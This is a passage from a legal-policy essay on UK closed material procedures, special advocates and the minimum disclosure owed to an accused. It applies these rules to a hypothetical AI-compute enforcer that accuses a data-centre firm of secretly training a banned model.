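Ministers described the choice as one between "justice through a closed material procedure or no justice at all", according to the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). They argued that immunity forced the government to pay off claims it might have defeated, and left the public without a ruling on serious allegations. Lord Dyson discussed an example of "no justice at all" in Al Rawi. A police informer sued for payment, and the court threw out his claim because a fair trial would have required the police to reveal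 what they had to keep secret. But Lord Dyson said this was the only case anyone had cited to the court in which secrecy had prevented a trial altogether. Settlements like the one in Al Rawi itself are better evidence for the ministers' argument, though they don't show which side would have won.

The argument also applies less well to the AI enforcer. In Al Rawi the government was defending itself against claims for money, and without its secret evidence it might have had to pay claimants who didn't deserve it. The AI enforcer has already taken the firm's chips. If it can't use its secret evidence, it may have to return them, which would be dangerous if the firm was training a banned model. But if it can use the evidence, an innocent firm may lose its business without finding out why.

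### How often courts use the Act

The Ministry of Justice (2026), in *Report on the use of closed material procedure*, counted 13 applications for a declaration between 25 June 2024 and 24 June 2025, 12 of them from ministers. Courts made 16 declarations in that period, nine on the new applications and seven on applications from earlier years. The other four new applications may still have been waiting for a decision when the period ended. Courts revoked no declarations, which could mean either that judges had chosen the right cases or that closed cases tend to stay closed.

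These figures cover only the 2013 Act. They exclude cases before SIAC, the Parole Board and the employment tribunals, which can also use closed material.

Two of the cases resemble the data-centre case. The chip maker Nexperia and the investment group LetterOne challenged orders under a 2021 law that lets ministers block or undo business deals on national security grounds. In LetterOne's case, ministers asked for a declaration in April 2023, and the court gave its open and closed judgments 19 months later. Nexperia's case began in the same year and had not finished by June 2025. Other cases take much longer, such as two linked claims against the Northern Ireland police for wrongful arrest and other wrongs, in which the police applied in January 2016 and the court dismissed the claims in 2025. A firm that couldn't use its chips for even 19 months might go out of business before it won its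 appeal.

### The Ouseley review and its critics

Duncan Ouseley, a former High Court judge, reviewed the Act's first five years. According to the government's reply, *Closed material procedure* (UK Government, 2024), he concluded that the Act was meeting its objectives and that the fears Parliament had heard about how it would work in practice had generally not come true. He also made 20 recommendations. But his terms of reference, which the Ministry of Justice published with his report, covered only how the Act was working, not whether Parliament should have passed it.

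His findings therefore leave the main objection to closed hearings unanswered. *Secret Evidence* (2009), by the human rights organisation JUSTICE, had called for an end to secret evidence, arguing that it is unreliable as well as unfair. The UK Government replied to Ouseley that closed procedures let judges examine official conduct in claims that might otherwise never go ahead. Both arguments can be right, because a judge who sees the power readings knows more than one who doesn't, but may also trust them too much.

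The government accepted most of Ouseley's recommendations. It agreed, for instance, that special advocates should be able to file their own closed grounds of challenge. It refused to let the advocates attend settlement talks, arguing that such talks deal mostly with open matters and take place outside secure rooms.

The government also wanted a "taint check" before every appointment, though Ouseley had thought it need not be automatic. Officials look at whether an advocate has learned anything in earlier closed cases that she might let slip to her new client. This could cause trouble for a worldwide AI enforcer that uses one detector everywhere. Any advocate who had studied the detector in one case would already know the secret in the next and might fail the check, leaving the firm with an advocate who had never seen the detector.

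Closed judgments create a similar problem. Lawyers with clearance could read paper copies in a library at the Royal Courts of Justice in London, but the UK Government conceded that this had not worked as intended and that advocates still relied on colleagues' memories of old cases. It promised two secure databases, one with full closed judgments and one with summaries of their legal principles. The summaries would probably not be enough for the AI enforcer's appellants. If a judge found in a closed case that the detector mistakes a certain climate model for AI training, a summary of legal principles might omit this because it is a finding of fact. An advocate for the next laboratory to run that model would need to be able to search the full judgments.

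## What a special advocate can and cannot do

The appellant's main protection in a closed hearing is the special advocate, who first argues for more disclosure and then contests the evidence that stays closed. A court can separate these tasks. *Closed material procedures in English family law* (2017) describes a case in which the judge decided without an advocate that certain material should stay secret, then appointed one to represent the parents.

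A special advocate represents an appellant's interests but is not responsible to the appellant under section 9 of the *Justice and Security Act 2013*. Nor does she take instructions from the appellant, as Chamberlain (2026) explained in *Al-Libi v Home Office*. The law officers who appoint her are also the chief legal advisers to ministers on the other side. Their dual role somewhat reduced trust in the system in its early years, when the government was detaining foreign terrorism suspects it couldn't deport, and some of the suspects refused to take part. After a parliamentary inquiry in 2005, the government let appellants nominate an advocate from a list of cleared lawyers, and nearly all now do. In 2006 it created a Special Advocates' Support Office. The office's staff belong to the Government Legal Department, but they are supposed to work independently of the colleagues who defend the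 government's cases.

According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021), the government later told Ouseley's review, in evidence it had not published, that the role of the appellant's own lawyers in choosing a special advocate "should be discouraged". Ouseley disagreed, because an appellant has an obvious reason to want someone with recent experience of similar cases.

### The question the advocate can't ask

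Once the advocate has received the closed material, she needs permission to discuss the case with the appellant. Lord Bingham, once Britain's senior Law Lord, compared the job to "taking blind shots at a hidden target". Chamberlain, a special advocate who later became a judge, described the effect in a 2012 newspaper article quoted in *Special Advocates* (Sandhurst, 2023). If the government alleged that his client had met a terrorist at a particular time, he could not ask whether the client had been there, or why. If the client had an alibi, neither Chamberlain nor the court would ever learn of it.

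The firm in the data-centre case may have evidence of its innocence in its own logs. Suppose the ripple in its power draw is a small dip every 20 minutes. The enforcer argues in its closed evidence that the dips fit a training run, which pauses at regular intervals to save its progress. But the firm's climate model also pauses to save its results, and its logs record the time of each pause. Anyone who compared the logs with the power readings would see that they match.

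Nobody can compare the dips with the logs, because the firm doesn't know that the enforcer has noticed the dips and the advocate doesn't know about the logs. She could find out by asking the firm whether anything in the building stops every 20 minutes, but she may not ask because the question would reveal what the enforcer measures.

The ban covers only what the advocate sends to the firm's lawyers. They can still send her whatever they like, so a well-advised firm would send all five weeks of logs without waiting for a question. The answer would be somewhere among millions of lines about temperatures, memory errors and failed disks, and as a lawyer she might not recognise it.

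A reviewing body that heard many similar appeals could partly solve this problem with a standard questionnaire. If every accused firm answered the same few hundred questions before its advocate saw any closed material, a question about pauses would reveal nothing about that firm's case. The list would need many questions about methods the enforcer doesn't use, so that violators couldn't work out from it which methods the enforcer does use. A questionnaire would probably suit an AI enforcer better than SIAC, because SIAC's cases have less in common.

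### What the advocates told Ouseley

In June 2021, 33 advocates sent Ouseley a joint account of their work. Between them they had experience of every case under the 2013 Act, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021). They distinguished the unfairness of any closed procedure from the unfairness the government adds by running it badly. Sandhurst quotes them as writing that broken government promises had made the procedures significantly more unfair than necessary.

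One of the advocates' complaints, recorded in Ouseley's report for the Ministry of Justice, was late disclosure. They said government lawyers tended to withhold a whole document by default and wait for the advocate to propose which parts the appellant could see. This slows the case and wastes the only period in which the advocate can talk freely with the appellant, because the appellant has little to respond to until that period is over.

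Permission may not be rare. Advocates and government lawyers agree some requests without going to the judge, and officials outside the litigation can clear messages that contain nothing sensitive. But the advocates said that the government "not infrequently" refused requests to tell the appellant's lawyers how strong the case looked, especially when the news was good. An appellant who knew this could take silence as a hopeful sign, so the refusals may protect less than they seem to. Clearance was also slow. In 2012 ministers promised to try to deal with procedural requests within 24 hours, but the advocates said that officials missed this target and that their comments often arrived after the deadline for using them.

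The government also complained that advocates increasingly used these requests to try to open up closed material. Ouseley said he couldn't decide who was at fault.

The advocates also lacked expert witnesses. The rules allow them to call evidence, but they described this power as largely illusory. Ouseley knew of only one case under the Act in which they had called experts, *K, A and B v Secretary of State for Defence*, which he had dealt with himself as a judge. The claimants said they had been secret informants for Britain in Afghanistan and wanted protection, relocation and compensation.

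In the data-centre case, a lack of experts would do more harm, because the dispute is about engineering. The advocate would need help from someone who has run climate models on thousands of chips to suspect an innocent explanation for the dips. The firm employs such people, but they can't see the closed material. The advocates asked Ouseley for the power to instruct experts who work only with open material, and he suggested that they pass the idea to the appellant's lawyers instead. But here, advising the firm to hire a specialist in power supplies would give the detection method away.

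The advocate may not see everything either. In SIAC, the government has sometimes blacked out parts of the closed documents it gave to advocates because it considered them irrelevant or because they contained highly sensitive identifying details, though the judge saw the full text. An AI enforcer might want to black out how its detector works, which would leave the advocate to challenge a conclusion without seeing the reasoning behind it.

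Advocates also have little say in settlements, which is how many cases end. At the time of Ouseley's report, all but one of the damages claims under the Act had settled and none had gone to trial. The government keeps advocates out of settlement talks, so they have almost no part in deciding what a claim is worth, even though they are the only lawyers on the claimant's side who know how strong the secret evidence is. If the AI enforcer offered to return half of a firm's chips in exchange for a confession, the firm would have to guess how strong the enforcer's evidence was.

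### Looser rules in Canada and at Guantánamo

Canadian courts make it easier than British ones for a lawyer who has seen the secret evidence to keep talking to the person it concerns. In *Charkaoui* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a procedure for deporting foreigners as security threats, under which only the judge and the government saw the secret evidence. Parliament responded in 2008 by creating special advocates. Once they have seen the secret material, they need the judge's authorisation to discuss the case, much as British ones do. But in *Harkat* (2014), the Supreme Court told judges to grant authorisation liberally and to refuse only if the minister proves a real rather than speculative risk of harmful disclosure. The ruling also required a minimum of disclosure to the person concerned.

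This approach would help the firm's advocate ask many questions, such as who else rents space in the building, but not questions about the dips, because the enforcer could easily prove that those would reveal its method. In a dispute about a detector, the most useful question often reveals how the detector works.

The United States allows still more contact between lawyer and client. Prisoners at Guantánamo Bay who challenge their detention in a federal court have their own lawyers, who can obtain security clearance and read much of the classified evidence. The lawyers can't pass it on, but they can keep visiting their clients and asking about their lives, as long as the questions reveal nothing classified. Unlike special advocates, these lawyers also owe their clients the ordinary duty of loyalty.

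The American arrangement relies on the lawyer's self-control. British officials fear that an advocate in that position might let something slip, even through a gesture or a facial expression. Ouseley thought this risk was "not a fanciful" one, but the Ministry of Justice report records that he had seen no evidence of an advocate accidentally disclosing national security material. The ban on contact may be part of the reason. An AI enforcer would probably insist on the British rule, because a single slip about the dips could spoil detection at every data centre it watches.

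### The refusal of 2024

Advocates have some leverage because the government can't rely on closed material unless an advocate has been appointed to test it. In October 2023 Angus McCullough, an advocate for more than 20 years, announced that he would take no new appointments. On 15 April 2024 a group of 25 advocates, 16 of them King's Counsel (senior barristers), told the Attorney General that they could not in good conscience accept new appointments until the government dealt with the system's defects. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024), the 25 made up most of the practising advocates in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

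The special advocates' main grievance was the lack of support. Ouseley had described years when the support office was short of cleared lawyers, and the government still had not responded to his recommendations 17 months after publishing them. Pay rates had not changed since 2001. Advocates had already called closed procedures "inherently unfair" before Parliament passed the Act (JUSTICE, 2012), but many had kept working in them, so secrecy alone had not driven them out.

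The UK government replied six weeks after the refusal, on the last day before Parliament dissolved for an election. In the foreword to its *Government response to the independent report*, it maintained that closed procedures properly balance fair and open justice with national security. But the ministry promised to take forward 16 of Ouseley's 20 recommendations, according to the legal magazine Law Gazette, and to work out with the support office what better training would require. In *Washed-up*, McCullough (2024) was profoundly disappointed, partly because the government had committed to few dates or concrete steps. He stayed out and left his colleagues to decide for themselves.

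Closed cases continued despite the refusal. Courts kept making declarations under the Act, and at least some claimants could still find advocates. The refusal may have led the government to reply sooner, though ministers had already promised a response by early 2024.

If advocates similarly refused to take part in an AI enforcer's closed hearings, the body reviewing the enforcer should take that seriously, because advocates are among the few outsiders who can tell when the hearings have become a formality. But refusing would put pressure on the enforcer only if the hearings could not go ahead without advocates, and AI advocates, if anyone built them, might never refuse.

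### The papers in Rachel Toney's safe

In January 2026 officials took a special advocate's papers while she was still using them. She was representing the interests of Mustafa al-Uzaybi, also known as Abu Faraj al-Libi, whom the United States has held at Guantánamo for nearly 20 years. He is suing the departments responsible for MI5 and MI6, Britain's domestic and foreign intelligence services. He says the CIA tortured him in secret prisons in 2005 and 2006 while the two services supplied questions for his interrogators. Rachel Toney, one of his two advocates, had also represented the interests of Abu Zubaydah, who settled a similar claim in July 2025.

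Toney kept closed files from the Zubaydah case in a safe at the offices she shares with other barristers. She twice asked officials to collect some of them, but nobody did. In November and December she used the files and her notes to argue that the government should disclose the same kind of material in al-Uzaybi's case. The government's lawyers also referred to the earlier case, and nobody objected. On 16 December Chamberlain ruled in her favour on the scope of disclosure.

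MI6 had first asked for the files in August and now became insistent. Toney offered to return them after a hearing on 23 February and said she might ask the judge to decide. In response, an MI6 lawyer raised the possibility of reporting her to her vetting officer or her professional regulator. An MI5 lawyer suggested writing to the Attorney General, who appoints advocates.

At 2.08 pm on 20 January, a government security officer emailed Toney to say that staff would collect the papers that day. She replied at 2.31 that she was out, that they would need her help to find the right files, and that she did not agree to them taking her own notes. The officer had already left and couldn't read his work email on his phone.

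After three o'clock, a security officer arrived with someone from the support office and a member of the legal team defending the government against al-Uzaybi. The chambers' staff opened the safe for them. The visitors looked through it, took the Zubaydah files and deleted a folder from Toney's secure laptop. They also took out papers she held for a tribunal that hears complaints against the intelligence agencies, but put them back when they realised what the papers were.

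The advocates went to court, and on 6 February the government agreed to an order to return everything. The head of its legal service apologised for "a collective failure". But the government did not confirm that Toney had done nothing improper until 25 March, when Chamberlain pressed its barrister.

Chamberlain gave judgment in June and declined to find that MI6 had acted for an improper purpose. Toney's effective use of the files had made MI6 want them back more urgently, but MI6 believed she had no right to use them that way, and Chamberlain accepted that it had general security reasons to object. He also found that the entry was lawful because the chambers' staff had allowed it.

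He did find five failures. Officials had suspected Toney of misconduct without any basis. Security staff had claimed that her notes belonged to the government, which could take them back at any time. The visit had been needlessly rushed, and the support office should have insisted on waiting for Toney and on keeping the opposing legal team away. Officials had given too little thought to confidential material in the safe, which might include messages from al-Uzaybi's own lawyers. They had given no thought to the papers from Toney's other work.

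Staff had at least sealed the papers in tamper-proof bags, and no lawyer for the government had read them. The visit mainly damaged trust, since an appellant who hears about it may hesitate to confide in his advocate. The government promised a protocol for handling such papers, and Chamberlain put off deciding on further steps until the protocol was ready.

### Comparing closed files

The case also decided that an advocate needs permission to use closed documents from one case in another. In ordinary litigation, a party who receives documents from the other side can generally use them only for that case, unless the court or the disclosing party agrees. The advocates argued that this rule didn't apply to them because they are not parties. Chamberlain accepted that, read strictly, the rule covers only parties, but held that the principle behind it also covers advocates, because they receive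 closed documents for one purpose. It makes no difference that they have no client or that the second case is also closed.

He didn't strictly have to decide this, because the government had already agreed to let Toney use the files. He added that he would certainly have given her permission if anyone had objected earlier.

The ruling leaves room for a valuable use of old files. Chamberlain noted that advocates have sometimes used what they learned in one case to show that the government had broken its disclosure duties in another, or its *duty of candour* (the duty to give the court all relevant material, including material that helps the other side). In 2006, someone comparing the closed files in two SIAC appeals reportedly found that the government had given contradictory evidence about a passport. Neither appellant could have found the contradiction, because neither could read the closed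 files.

Against an AI enforcer, this kind of comparison might be an advocate's best tool. If one detector produces the evidence in every case, an advocate with 20 closed files could notice that the enforcer had treated a 20-minute dip as proof of training in one case and as harmless in another. She could do this without questioning any appellant. She would need permission under Chamberlain's ruling to use what she had found, but a judge would have good reason to give it. Using separate advocates would be a greater obstacle, because each would see only one file.

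A reviewing body could give one team of advocates permanent access to all the closed files. The team's members would know too much to meet appellants safely, so each appellant would still need a separate advocate. The team would also be an obvious target for anyone trying to steal the detection method.

### Whether advocates change the result

It is hard to say how often advocates make a difference, because much of their work stays in closed judgments. Judges who regularly hear such cases have high confidence in the system, according to a 2010 appeal ruling that Chamberlain cites. But a judge can't easily tell what an advocate has missed.

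Special advocates' effect on disclosure is easier to see. *Closed material procedures in English family law* reports a case in which the judge estimated that about 90% of the secret material reached the parties after advocates had tested it, which suggests that most of it need not have been secret. In the High Court's *Witness IIA126 v Chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan* (2026), advocates for a group of Afghan families settled all the interim issues by agreement. The judge credited their careful work with getting the claimant a gist of some of the closed material.

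Special advocates have also won a case for people who didn't know it existed. The government had excluded a judge and a journalist, both identified in a leaked dataset about the relocation of Afghans, from the relocation scheme it set up after the leak. Neither knew of these decisions, so special advocates challenged them in closed proceedings and won in April 2024. The court published an open version of the judgment only in August 2025, according to the Administrative Court Blog's *Divisional Court publishes CLOSED judgment in successful challenge* (2025).

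The ban on contact probably did little harm in that case, because the two claimants could hardly have explained decisions they had never heard of. Ouseley observed that closed hearings often deal with issues on which the claimant couldn't give useful evidence. Advocates are likely to do best in such cases, where the mistake is in the government's own papers. In the data-centre case, the enforcer's papers could be accurate, including every power reading, and its conclusion could still be wrong. The proof of the error would be in the firm's logs.

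## How much of the case must be summarised for the accused

The firm can use the proof in its logs only if it knows enough about the accusation to look for it. In a closed hearing, it has to learn this from the gist. Under SIAC's rules and the 2013 Act, a gist can't contain anything that would be harmful to disclose, which in some cases would leave almost nothing to say. Human rights law sometimes overrides this and guarantees the appellant a minimum of information. European, British and Canadian courts have set that minimum at different levels, and in some kinds of case British courts have set none.

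### The detainees in A v United Kingdom

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial when it couldn't deport them. Eleven of them complained to the European Court of Human Rights. In *A and others v United Kingdom* (2009), the court examined how SIAC had reviewed the detention of nine of these men. It found that four had not had a fair chance to challenge their detention, because the government had told them too little about the case against them for them to answer it. The court reached this conclusion even though SIAC had seen all the evidence, special advocates had taken part, and it had no reason to think that any of the secrecy was excessive.

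The five who lost had received specific allegations, such as meetings with named suspects at particular times and places. A suspect can answer such an allegation even if he never learns who reported him. The court's example, which the House of Lords later quoted, was an allegation that a suspect had been at a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. He could give his advocate an alibi or an innocent reason for being there.

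Two of the winners knew little more than that the government thought they belonged to extremist groups, so neither could do much except deny membership. SIAC had called the open case against one of them "insubstantial". It had relied on closed material against the other, believing that the material could have no innocent explanation.

The other two winners were in a position closer to the firm's in the data-centre case. The government had shown them evidence about money, including large sums that had passed through one man's bank account, but withheld the evidence connecting the money to terrorism, which was the part they most needed to answer. The firm would have the same problem if the enforcer disclosed the sales records and the satellite image but none of its reasons for thinking the chips were training a model.

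The court drew from these cases the general rule that a hearing is unfair if the open material consists only of general assertions and the judge relies solely or decisively on closed material.

### AF (No 3) and the unanswerable case

The Strasbourg ruling came a little over a week before the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, was due to hear three similar appeals. The appellants, known as AF, AN and AE, were under control orders, which let a minister restrict the liberty of anyone the minister had reasonable grounds to suspect of involvement in terrorism. Lord Phillips (2009) says in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* that Britain had imposed such orders on 38 people.

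The most serious open allegation against AE was that he had "a considerable jihadi pedigree" and had taken part in terrorist training before he came to Britain. The allegation gave no place or date. The government alleged that AF had links with extremists, but he showed that his links with the people it named were innocent. Both sides agreed that the open material gave no reasonable grounds to suspect AF, so the case against him rested on the closed material.

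The judge who read that material found that AF's special advocates had done everything they reasonably could, but that their efforts had been ineffective without instructions from AF. On one part of the case, though, the judge was "quite sure" that no challenge could have succeeded.

This raised the question of whether a judge may withhold evidence from the accused when disclosing it would make no difference. The argument for withholding it is that if the evidence has no possible answer, disclosure can't change the result and might needlessly expose an informant. The Court of Appeal had largely accepted this argument. It held that fairness required no fixed minimum of disclosure, or that if there was a minimum, the information AF had received could be enough, though the court admitted that this information was "very little indeed".

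Stephen Sedley, the dissenting judge in the Court of Appeal, thought that after hearing only one side it is "seductively easy" to believe that a case has no answer. Most lawyers, he wrote, have called a respectable witness with apparently conclusive evidence and then watched ten minutes of well-informed cross-examination destroy it. So a judge can never know what difference disclosure would have made.

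Phillips was not fully persuaded, because a control order required only reasonable suspicion and he thought some closed evidence was bound to raise suspicion so strong that nothing the accused said could dispel it. He believed that, with good advocates and experienced judges, courts could have applied the "makes no difference" principle without much risk of injustice.

Phillips nevertheless saw strong reasons for a firm rule. Reasonable suspicion is such a low standard that it can also rest on facts that officials have misread and the accused could explain. He did not want to rely on a judge to tell these cases from the ones the accused could not answer. He also thought that people restricted without explanation would resent it, as would their families and friends, and that the public should be able to see justice done rather than take it on trust.

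In any case, he considered that the Strasbourg court had settled the matter. However strong the closed case may be, the accused must know enough about the allegations to give effective instructions in reply, but need not know the details or sources of the evidence. Macdonald (2009) reported in *New judgment SSHD v AF ors 2009 UKHL 28 appeal allowed* that all nine judges allowed the appeals.

Lord Hoffmann agreed with the result, though he had argued in an earlier case that a special advocate was always a sufficient safeguard. He said that the Strasbourg court's ruling was wrong and might well destroy the system of control orders, but that Britain had a treaty obligation to follow it. The legal blog Head of Legal argued that he should have refused to follow the ruling, because the Human Rights Act only required him to take it into account.

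The blog sympathised with some of his concerns. It said that officials could almost always safely disclose more than they did, but that a gist might still expose an informant or show a suspect what the security services had failed to discover. An AI enforcer would face this second risk too. If a firm has two hidden clusters and receives a gist about only one, it may conclude that the other has not been found.

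Sedley's warning would apply especially to an AI enforcer that expressed its certainty as a probability. Suppose its detector gives a 99.9% probability that the firm was training a model. A judge might well decide that the firm could have no answer. But if the developers never tested the detector on the firm's climate model, it could give the same probability when the firm was only simulating the climate.

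### Courts that ask for less

Phillips tied the minimum to people who face consequences as severe as those of a control order. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), the UK Supreme Court declined to extend that minimum to an employment dispute. The Home Office had suspended Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer, after police arrested his brother and cousin over a suspected plot to blow up airliners. Nobody alleged that he was involved, but officials feared that someone might pressure him to misuse his position. He sued for race and religious discrimination, and the Home Office relied partly on closed material in its defence.

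The court held, by eight judges to one, that he had no automatic right to a gist. His liberty was not at stake, he was seeking damages, and a duty to disclose might have forced the Home Office to give up a case it could have won. That last reason is also the ministers' argument for closed hearings, and it is easier to accept for a claim against the government than for a penalty the government has imposed.

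In *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice set a firmer minimum for a different kind of case, in which a state refuses entry to an EU citizen. ZZ, a French and Algerian citizen, had lived in Britain for years before the government refused, on national security grounds, to let him back in. SIAC dismissed his appeal for reasons it explained only in its closed judgment. The Court of Justice ruled that the state must, in any event, tell the person the essence of the grounds for refusing entry.

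The court gave people a weaker right to see the evidence than to know the grounds. A state may sometimes withhold evidence if disclosure would endanger people or reveal its methods of investigation. Under the AI enforcer, the firm would therefore have a right to be told that it is accused of a training run, but not necessarily to be told about the ripple. The court assumed that grounds and methods can be separated, as they usually can in an immigration case.

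Canada's minimum is similar. In *Harkat*, the Supreme Court of Canada held that a person facing deportation as a security threat must know enough to give meaningful instructions to his own lawyers and meaningful guidance to the special advocates. A judge can't lower this minimum, however important the secrets are. Harkat still lost because the court thought he had been told enough.

*Muhammad and Muhammad v Romania* (2020), another Strasbourg ruling, was more flexible. Romania had expelled two Pakistani students on the basis of secret documents. During the proceedings, the students learned which legal provisions applied but not what they were accused of doing. The Romanian intelligence service then gave more detail in a press release than the students had received in court.

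The judges asked whether an independent authority had checked the need for secrecy and whether other safeguards had made up for the secrecy. The less a state tells a person, the stronger those safeguards have to be. The judges found Romania's safeguards too weak and ruled for the students by 14 votes to three.

An AI enforcer might prefer this sliding scale because it could offer safeguards that no intelligence service has, such as a record of every decision its detector has made. These safeguards might justify a shorter gist in some cases. But no number of safeguards could fully replace telling the firm what to look for, because they would not bring the firm's logs to anyone's attention.

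### Who started the dispute

The English High Court had to choose between AF (No 3) and Tariq in a case about Amanat Ullah, a Pakistani man who couldn't collect a legal settlement. He says British forces captured him in Baghdad in 2004. The United States then held him without trial in Afghanistan until 2014. He sued the British government over his treatment, and in 2019 it settled for a substantial sum without admitting liability.

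By then the US Treasury had listed Ullah's name as an alias of Abdul Rehman al-Dakhil, a commander in the Pakistani militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba. His solicitors risked prosecution if they paid him, so they asked the National Crime Agency for consent, which it refused. Ullah says he is a rice trader and this is a case of mistaken identity.

The government argued that Ullah was living freely in Pakistan and that the agency had only reacted to a request. Jay (2023) rejected this in *Amanat Ullah, R (on the application of) v National Crime Agency*. He held that the question was whether the state had acted against Ullah or restricted his fundamental rights, and that the refusal was much like an order to freeze his assets. The AF (No 3) minimum therefore applied. Tariq's case was different because he had chosen to bring a discrimination claim.

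Jay added that the minimum would not have applied to Ullah's earlier claim for damages. The same man could therefore have a right to a gist when the state withholds his money but not when he sues it for torture. The distinction is that a claimant is asking a court for something, while a person under a restriction has already lost something. But this distinction is less clear than it looks, because the Home Office had already suspended Tariq when he sued.

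The firm in the data-centre case would have the stronger kind of claim to a summary, because the enforcer has taken its chips. Being a company wouldn't weaken that claim, since courts have already applied the AF (No 3) minimum to financial restrictions on a bank.

An enforcer might try to avoid the minimum by presenting its penalties as refusals of permission. Under the draft agreement described by Scher and colleagues, medium-sized training runs need advance approval, so the enforcer could withhold approval for secret reasons and claim that it had taken nothing away. Ullah's case suggests that a court should look at the effect on the firm. But if the enforcer returned the chips and the firm sued for lost income, the firm might be in Tariq's position and receive no gist.

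Jay also explained how a judge should decide what the minimum contains, comparing it to an atom. The centre is what the person must always know to give effective instructions. For details further out, the judge may weigh their usefulness against the danger of disclosing them. She should also consider the gist as a whole instead of going through the secrets one by one.

The special advocates had already seen the closed material, so Ullah would have to instruct his own solicitors. Jay decided that Ullah had not received enough information to do so, because he could offer only a general denial. Jay set out the further information only in his closed judgment.

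### Gists that say too little to use

A gist can also be so vague that it is safe to disclose but useless. In December 2025 the UK Supreme Court considered two such gists from the inquest into the death of Liam Paul Thompson, who was shot by gunmen in a taxi in Belfast in April 1994. His family suspects that the police colluded with the killers or failed to stop them. An inquest can't use a closed material procedure, so the coroner excluded seven folders of sensitive documents under public interest immunity. She then proposed to publish a gist of the seventh folder.

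The government objected under its policy of *neither confirm nor deny*, which means refusing to say whether a source, method or operation exists, even when the truthful answer would be harmless. If officials deny that one man is an informer but refuse to comment on another, people will assume that the second man is one, so officials have to refuse in both cases. *In the matter of an application by the Secretary of State* (Sales and Stephens, 2025) noted that the immunity rules behind this policy also protect secret surveillance methods. Similarly, if an AI enforcer told one firm that it had not used power readings, it would have to tell every other firm for which that was true, and its silence would then alert the firms where it had used them.

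The police objected to the coroner's first gist but proposed a second, which they considered general enough to be harmless. The government still objected. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed its appeal and ruled that neither gist should be disclosed. One reason was that the inquest had missed Parliament's deadline of 1 May 2024 for such inquests to finish hearing evidence. Sales and Stephens also thought that both gists were too abstract for the coroner to base any useful finding on them, so even a modest risk would have outweighed the small benefit of disclosure.

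The court also told judges to accept a minister's view of the harm unless it is irrational or has no evidence behind it, and then to decide for themselves whether justice matters more. The coroner had assumed, without first asking the minister, that a careful gist removed the danger.

This gives officials considerable power, and the evidence in the case was unimpressive. An MI5 officer swore that the second gist would damage national security, but he had not read the folder it summarised and gave only general reasons. The government accepted that he could and should have given more detail. Deb, Murray and Tan (2025), in *Legacy Issues*, blame much of the 30-year delay in the inquest on the government's determination to conceal the role of state agents and its blanket use of the policy.

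An AI enforcer would have a weaker claim to such deference. The Supreme Court defers to ministers partly because they have expert advice and partly because they are politically accountable. The enforcer might have the expertise, but voters couldn't remove it. A reviewing body should therefore ask the enforcer for evidence that a particular gist would help violators.

The Thompson ruling doesn't change the minimum in AF (No 3), because an inquest has no accused. In August 2026 the High Court relied on Thompson in *The King on the application of Witness IIA126* (Farbey, 2026), but that ruling doesn't change the minimum either. The claimant, who held a senior military post in Afghanistan, wants a public inquiry to let him or his lawyers into secret hearings about alleged killings by British special forces. The court has not yet decided his claim, and the ruling concerns only what he may see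 while he pursues it.

Farbey had to apply two tests because the case involved two kinds of secret. If disclosure would damage national security, the 2013 Act did not let her weigh that harm against open justice. For other sensitive material, she could. The claimant got no further disclosure under either test. He complained that the inquiry's gist of the secret hearings was less detailed than its other gists, but she found that it was short and did not lack "meaningful content".

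His background also counted against a proposal to show closed material to his lawyers in confidence. Farbey feared that they might accidentally reveal something to him, and that a man presented as having inside knowledge would be better able to work out the rest. A gist presumably carries the same risk. An engineer who has trained large models might guess the rest of the detection method from reading that the enforcer relied on power readings, while a lawyer would learn only that fact.

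### Four gists for the data-centre case

Suppose that the enforcer's reviewing body has to choose among four gists for the accused firm. The shortest contains only a bare accusation:

"The enforcer suspects the firm of prohibited AI development."

The firm can deny this, or send in every record it has and hope that something helps. Violators learn almost nothing from this gist, since they already know from the penalty that the enforcer suspected the firm. It would fail under AF (No 3) for the same reason as AE's "jihadi pedigree".

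A dated allegation would say more:

"Between 3 March and 7 April, the firm used more than 1,000 undeclared chips at its harbour site for a training run of about 3×10²⁴ FLOP."

The firm can now respond to the accusation. It might show that the chips were out of order in March, that another customer had rented them, or that it had permission. It could also submit the output of its climate simulation, with an estimate of the computing it needed. The enforcer might reply that the firm could have produced the output on other machines, but the two sides would at least be arguing about the same allegation.

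Violators would learn from the gist that the enforcer can find a cluster of this size and estimate roughly how much computation it did. How much else they learn depends on the wording. If the gist put the run at 3.14×10²⁴ FLOP, they might infer that the enforcer had measured the site continuously, while "above the limit" would reveal much less. Rounding the figure does little harm to the firm's defence unless the firm claims that the run was just under the limit, but giving the dates only as "spring" could deprive it of an alibi.

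A third possibility is to add the type of evidence:

"The enforcer relies on readings of the site's electricity consumption."

The firm could then put a meter on its power supply and run the climate model again. A good engineer would probably notice that consumption dips every 20 minutes and that the logs record a pause each time. The firm could submit the pauses as an explanation for the dips without learning whether the enforcer had relied on them. It could also check whether another tenant shares the supply.

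But violators would know they have to disguise their power consumption. If they had thought eight types of evidence equally likely, the gist would give away three bits of information by the measure used for rulings. They still wouldn't know which pattern matters, so they would have to smooth out every fluctuation, perhaps with large batteries. That should cost more than a filter for one known ripple, and some violators might not find it worthwhile. The enforcer could also mention power readings alongside methods it had not used, though an honest firm would then have to investigate each of them.

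The fullest gist would describe the pattern itself:

"Consumption at the site dipped every 20 minutes, which the enforcer attributes to a training run saving its progress."

With this information, the firm could match the dips to its logs in an afternoon. A violator at any other site could defeat the detector almost as quickly by saving at irregular intervals or keeping the chips busy during each pause.

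### Allegations and detectors

The dated allegation comes closest to the Strasbourg court's training camp example. The firm learns what it is accused of doing, where and when, but not how the enforcer found out. In many cases that would be fair. If the firm's defence is that the chips were broken or that somebody else was using them, it can prove this from its own records without knowing whether the enforcer relied on a power meter or an informant.

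A gist that leaves out the detection method is not enough when the firm says that the detector was wrong. The firm and the enforcer may agree about the building, the dates, the chips and even the power consumption, but disagree about whether those facts show training or a climate simulation. The enforcer uses its detection method to answer that question, so a gist without the method leaves out what the firm needs to dispute.

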